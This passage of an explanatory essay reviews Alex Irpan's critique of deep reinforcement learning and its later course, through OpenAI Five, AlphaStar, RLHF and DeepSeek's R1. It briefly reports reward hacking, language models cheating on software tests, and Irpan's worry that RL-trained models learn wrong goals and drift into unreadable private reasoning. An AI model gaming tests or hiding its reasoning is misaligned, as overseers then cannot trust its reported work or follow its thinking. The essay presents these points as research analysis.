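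Irpan claims that local optima are much more common than reward hacking, but he gives no count to support this. The claim is plausible for agents that begin with random behaviour, because they can get stuck just by ending their exploration too soon, while a hack requires them to discover something that earns more reward than the intended solution. Reward hacks also make better stories, so they are probably overrepresented in talks and papers. The balance may well differ for language models, which already have considerable skill when RL begins and can find exploits that a robot acting at random never would.

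The difficulty of exploration hasn't gone away. Bahrpeyma still counts sparse and delayed rewards among the central obstacles to efficient RL in 2026.

### Success that doesn't carry over

An agent may also learn behaviour that works in only one situation, as the single-game Atari networks did. Irpan's more surprising examples are agents that failed in the same game when only the other player changed.

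One comes from his own work with Raghu, Irpan and colleagues (2017), in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* In this game an attacker tries to move at least one piece to the top of a board with K levels. At each turn the attacker divides the remaining pieces into two groups. The defender destroys one group, and every piece in the other moves up a level. A piece at level i counts for

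2^−(K − i)

which is the probability that it would reach the top if the defender chose groups by tossing a coin. If the pieces add up to less than 1 at the start, the defender can always win by destroying the group with the higher total.

The researchers trained defenders against an attacker that played optimally, dividing the pieces as evenly as possible, and the defenders did well. They then replaced it with a weaker attacker that made uneven groups, with only 10% to 40% of the total value in the smaller group. This should have made the choice easier, but the defenders did worse. The defenders had seen almost nothing but close decisions, and apparently hadn't learned the general rule. Some even got the simplest case wrong, sometimes destroying an empty group when the other group had one piece.

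Since the exact solution is known, an impossible task or a badly designed reward can't explain the result. The winning rule is also simple enough for a network with no hidden layers to represent.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem in laser tag. Two agents moved around a grid, each seeing only part of it, and scored a point for hitting the other twice with a beam of light. The researchers trained several pairs in runs that differed only in the random seed, then matched player 1 from one run with player 2 from another. On the smallest map, the two players' combined score was 30.4 for pairs that had trained together and 20.0 for the mixed pairs, a drop of 34%. On the largest map, it fell from 20.2 to 5.7, or 72%. Because the score combines both players' points, the drop means that the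 mixed pairs made far fewer successful hits in total, not that one player beat the other.

The loss almost disappeared in two other games, where the agents collected apples or walked to a destination and didn't need to react much to each other. In laser tag, Lanctot and colleagues reduced the loss to 6% on the smallest map and 15% on the largest by training each agent against a mixture of opponents.

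AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero trained largely by playing against themselves, yet they could beat opponents they had never met, which seems to contradict these results. Irpan suspects that two agents learning at the same pace keep challenging each other, but that if one learns much faster, it overfits to the other's weaknesses. Raghu and colleagues found some support for this. Defenders trained alongside a learning attacker coped noticeably better with the unfamiliar, uneven attacker than those trained against the fixed optimal one. But the laser-tag agents also learned together, using the same algorithm, and still overfitted, so an equal pace is probably not enough unless the opponents are also varied.

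Irpan accepted that training in a wide range of environments should in principle solve the problem, but he didn't think deep RL could yet handle a diverse set of tasks. Researchers now routinely train agents in varied environments. In the version of laser tag used in *MAESTRO* (2023), a program generates training maps from 5 × 5 to 15 × 15 squares, with walls covering up to half of each map and both players placed at random. An agent can't do well there by memorising one map. The four-legged robot that trained in simulation and then hiked in the Alps is stronger evidence of progress, because real mountain paths differ from any simulated terrain. It could walk in places it had never seen, which is much more than Irpan's examples could do, but much less than learning one task and then performing a different one.

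## When did Irpan expect deep RL to work, and what happened?

The later part of the essay is more hopeful. Irpan lists projects in which deep RL had learned something impressive or beaten comparable earlier work. He looks for what they had in common and finds five conditions that make learning easier. He writes that none of them is necessary, but that meeting more of them is better.

### Five conditions

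Nearly unlimited experience helps, because more data makes learning easier. In Go, a computer can play as many games as its owners can pay for. Simplifying the problem also helps. Dota 2 is a video game normally played by two teams of five, but OpenAI's first bot played only the early part of one-on-one games in which both sides used one particular character. Irpan didn't mind this, since there is little point in working on a hard problem before anyone knows whether the easier one is solvable. A third advantage is self-play, in which the same agent controls both sides of a competitive game, as AlphaZero did. Self-play had produced the most stable and successful learning of all the settings Irpan looked at.

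The other two conditions concern the reward. Ideally, the agent can learn from the reward but can't game it, as with a reward of +1 for winning at Go and −1 for losing. If the designers have to shape the reward, it should at least be rich, meaning it comes often and soon after the action that earned it. In the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee, researchers can reward an agent for the damage it deals, so it learns something from every hit it lands.

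Irpan drew this list only from successes. To know how much the conditions help, we would also need to know how many failed projects met them. Some of Irpan's own failures met several. Pendulum and HalfCheetah, for example, both provided plenty of simulated experience and a reward at every step. The list is therefore more useful for identifying projects likely to fail than for predicting that the others will succeed.

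Few practical deep RL projects had succeeded by 2018. The best commercial uses Irpan could find were two Google projects: one reduced the power used by data centres, and the other, AutoML Vision, designed image classifiers automatically. He had expected to find examples in recommendation systems, but believed that simpler methods still dominated there. He thought deep RL probably wasn't robust enough for wide use, though companies that had made it work might have been keeping quiet.

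### Neural architecture search

The essay's case study is neural architecture search, in which a computer program designs neural networks. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained a network called the controller to design other networks, one choice at a time. For each layer, it chose the number and size of the filters, which detect patterns in an image, and which earlier layers to connect. The researchers then trained the resulting network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and tested it on 5,000 photographs held back from training. The reward was the cube of its accuracy on those photographs. Because of the cubing, a one-point gain increases the reward more when accuracy is already high. Going from 94% to 95% adds 0.027, while going from 70% to 71% adds 0.015.

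The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, on 800 graphics processors. The best design had an error rate of 4.47% on new photographs. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to each layer themselves, which reduced the error rate to 3.65%. A comparable network designed by people had an error rate of 3.74%, and another version of it had 3.46%.

Irpan thought 12,800 examples was very few compared with the millions that deep RL needed elsewhere, even though each example meant training a whole network. He attributed this efficiency to the reward, which was based on accuracy, the quality the designers wanted to improve. Even a choice that raised accuracy by one percentage point earned a higher reward. He also suspected that design choices affect accuracy fairly independently, so a good choice helps whatever the others are.

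If the problem is that favourable, simpler methods should do well on it too. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, chose designs at random, trained each one briefly and kept only the best quarter at each stage for further training. The error rate on CIFAR-10 was 2.85%, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a later RL method that needed much less computation than Zoph and Le's. On a language task the two were practically tied. Earlier comparisons had tried few random designs. The ENAS researchers tried one and another group tried eight, while Li and Talwalkar tried more than 300 on the language task.

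Li and Talwalkar didn't rerun the original search because Google hadn't released its code. Zoph and Le had made their own comparison and found that RL beat random search. In a follow-up, *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), RL's best design beat the best random one by more than one percentage point in accuracy. The results probably differ because the performance of random search depends heavily on the set of possible designs. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), the best of k random designs should be in the top 100/k per cent, so 300 tries should reach the top third of one per cent. That is good enough when experts have already filled the set with strong designs, but random search does badly on large, varied sets.

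RL had lost its prominence in the field by the time of the survey, after evolutionary methods and Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model to choose what to try next, had beaten it in direct comparisons. Irpan's example still shows that deep RL can succeed with relatively few examples when the reward is informative. But the problem didn't need deep RL, and it became another example of his complaint that other methods often perform better.

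### Nine possible futures

Irpan saw no reason why deep RL couldn't work given more time, and he described nine ways it might happen:

- Agents settle into local optima that are still better than human performance.
- Faster hardware makes inefficient learning affordable.
- Extra learning signals make up for sparse rewards.
- Agents learn good models of their environments and need less experience.
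- Another method does most of the training, and RL only fine-tunes the result.
- Agents learn the reward function from human demonstrations or ratings.
- Agents transfer knowledge from earlier tasks to new ones.
- Good priors, meaning useful starting assumptions about real-world tasks, shorten the learning.
- Harder and more varied environments make learning easier, because the agent can't overfit to one of them.

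Model-based Atari agents have since given some support to the fourth of these, and robots trained on varied terrain have given some to the last. The clearest tests of the others came from two video games and from language models.

### More hardware

In the essay, Irpan doubted that hardware would fix everything. Four months later, OpenAI announced that OpenAI Five, a team of five agents, had beaten amateur teams at Dota 2. Irpan (2018) was most surprised that OpenAI had used plain PPO, a standard algorithm, because a decision in Dota 2 may affect the result only much later, and he had expected learning from such delayed effects to require something new. OpenAI had instead used 256 graphics processors and trained on batches of more than a million observations. Irpan had previously attributed AI's abilities about equally to hardware and software, but he now leaned towards 60-40 for hardware.

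He gave OpenAI Five about a 50% chance of beating a professional team that August. It lost, but in 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. The problem was still a simplified one, as Irpan pointed out in his post *OpenAI Finals*, because the teams could choose from only 17 characters. That allows

C(17,5) × C(12,5) × 2 = 9,801,792

pairs of teams (C(17,5) is the number of ways to choose five characters from 17), few enough for a computer to evaluate every one. With the full set of characters, the agents would have had to learn how to choose a team.

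DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, combined more computing power with a head start. DeepMind (2019) first trained it to imitate games played by people, then used RL to train a population of agents for 14 days, mostly against one another. In *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, Irpan (2019) wrote that he hadn't expected imitation to work at all in such a long game. An imitator's small mistakes lead to situations that its human examples rarely cover, where it makes bigger mistakes. If it has an average error of ε at each of T steps, the total error can grow in proportion to T²ε, so doubling the length of a game can quadruple the error. Yet imitation alone reached the level of a Gold player, one of the game's middle ranks. Irpan guessed that with enough games from players of different abilities, the data already included recoveries from many kinds of mistake.

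After about seven days of RL, AlphaStar beat the professional StarCraft player TLO, who was using a race (one of the game's three sides) that he didn't normally play. After another seven days it beat MaNa, who was playing his usual race. It then lost a live game to MaNa when it had to view the map more as a person does. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* recounts the dispute over how fair the earlier matches had been. In 2016 Irpan had guessed that beating a StarCraft professional would take five to ten years, and the project got its first win in almost three.

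He concluded from these projects that large RL projects either fail or, once they work, become very good with enough computing power. This fits his original complaints fairly well. Hardware greatly improved systems that could already learn, in games that supplied unlimited experience, but researchers still had to get those systems to learn in the first place.

In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (August 2020), Irpan wrote that deep RL had improved "a little faster than I expected" and transfer learning more slowly than he expected. He attributed 65% of progress towards human-level AI to computing power, and raised this to about 80% by January 2024. These figures are intuitions rather than measurements, and he called dividing progress this way a "horrid simplification", but computing power's share has risen with each estimate.

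### RL on top of a pretrained model

The most important change came from language models. A developer first pretrains a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people then compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and RL trains the model to score well with that network. The usual objective is to maximise

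E[R] − β × KL(π, π₀)

where R is the learned reward, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model before RL. KL measures how far the two models' answers have diverged, and β sets the penalty for diverging.

RLHF combines several of the developments that Irpan thought might make deep RL work better. The reward is learned, RL is a fine-tuning step, and pretraining supplies a prior about language and the world. Transfer also arrived, though not in the form he had expected. In 2018 he was excited about metalearning, in which an agent practises on many related tasks so that it can learn the next one quickly. Predicting text turned out to prepare a model for a far wider range of tasks, and in 2024 he wrote that specialised transfer techniques were going unused.

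In January 2024 Irpan recalled how he used to answer people who criticized deep RL as inefficient. He would agree that learning from scratch was "insane" but say that it was a useful way to test algorithms, and that in the long run people would apply RL to a model that had already learned by other means. "I got my wish, except I'm not happy about it," he wrote. People who worked on RLHF had told him that almost any RL algorithm gave acceptable results if the preference data were good, so it was hard to justify looking for better ones. Much of the improvement had also come from supervised training. A model with 1.5 billion parameters that had trained on examples of following instructions did better than one with 175 billion that hadn't.

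RL became much more important through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses problems whose answers a program can check. A well-documented example is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which the Chinese company described first in the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and then in *Nature*, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers applied RL directly to a pretrained model, without first showing it worked examples. They rewarded correct final answers and the required format, but did not prescribe how the model should reason. Its average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to write longer answers, check its work and try alternative approaches.

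R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the final model, R1, the researchers added supervised examples and more rounds of RL. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, hardly more than R1-Zero, but it scored 83.3% on a test of following instructions, compared with R1-Zero's 46.6%. The first set of supervised examples had reduced the AIME score to 59.0%, and further RL restored it, so RL was doing much more than making final refinements, at least on mathematics.

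### How RLVR fits the five conditions

RLVR largely meets the condition on experience. A model can attempt a problem as often as its developer can pay for, and a program checks each answer quickly, although someone still has to supply hard problems with known answers. RLVR also simplifies the task by restricting training to questions with checkable answers. Because of this restriction, R1-Zero did less well at writing and general questions.

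It has no self-play. R1-Zero had no opponent that improved along with it, so its developers had to provide problems of suitable difficulty.

The reward is unusually clear in mathematics, where the final answer is either right or wrong. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* contrasts this with human preferences, which are subjective. The reward is less reliable for code, since language models have learned to cheat on software tests.

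Irpan's last condition applies only to shaped rewards, but the reason behind it is a serious problem for RLVR. A model may write thousands of words and then receive a single 1 or 0, which doesn't show which step was right. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, gets something out of this by comparing several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt i receives an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

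and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Pretraining makes up for the sparse reward by making some early successes likely. If R1-Zero's starting success rate of 15.6% applied to every problem, a group of eight attempts would include at least one correct answer 74% of the time. A network that began by producing random symbols would practically never succeed. Starting the Lego-stacking arm close to the finish helped in the same way. Guo and colleagues also give much of the credit to their starting model, which they say already had "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks."

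### New abilities or old ones?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RLVR teaches a model anything new. They compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but less likely to find some others.

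A model with hundreds of attempts might reach a right answer by faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in one problem set. For 24 out of 25, at least one solution was sound. They also found the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by guessing is nearly impossible.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found much the same for ordinary RLVR, which lowered the average pass@256 of five models by 0.5 percentage points. They attributed this to problems on which every attempt fails. To make those problems useful for training, they identified the ones each model could barely solve or couldn't solve in 256 attempts, trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then applied RL. After three rounds, average pass@256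 was 9.8 points higher than for the original models. RL alone doesn't explain this gain, because the teacher supplied the new reasoning. Cai and colleagues also cite research in which longer, carefully controlled RL extended what models could solve.

The disagreement depends partly on what counts as having an ability. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256, so it gets nearly full credit under pass@256. Someone who needs a single reliable answer would say it can't solve the problem. By Irpan's practical standard, making a rare success dependable is a large achievement. The evidence that ordinary RLVR mostly does this is fairly strong for models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, but it is weak evidence about much larger models and longer training.

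### Irpan's later worry

By December 2024, Irpan was working on an AI safety team, and he was uneasy about OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. He thought RLHF had caused few problems because the penalty for drifting from the original model worked so well, and because developers had only needed to guide models in shallow ways. Heavier use of RL would mean relying more on the reward. "RL and search are uniquely awful at learning the wrong goal," he wrote. He guessed that a system trained mainly by supervised learning would be 5 to 50 times more likely to be aligned (to have the goals its designers intended) than an equally capable one trained mainly by RL and search.

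He gave no calculation for that range. He was more specifically concerned that models would stop reasoning in language people could read, since there were already reports of o1 switching unexpectedly into Chinese or Sanskrit. He speculated that pressure to reason concisely was pushing it towards a private shorthand. The following month, DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero mixed languages, which supports his concern but not his explanation, because R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training. Guo and colleagues suggest that it mixed languages because its starting model was trained mainly on Chinese and English.

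In August, Irpan (2026) wrote that "model misbehavior does not feel handled." He didn't blame RL in particular or revisit whether it works.
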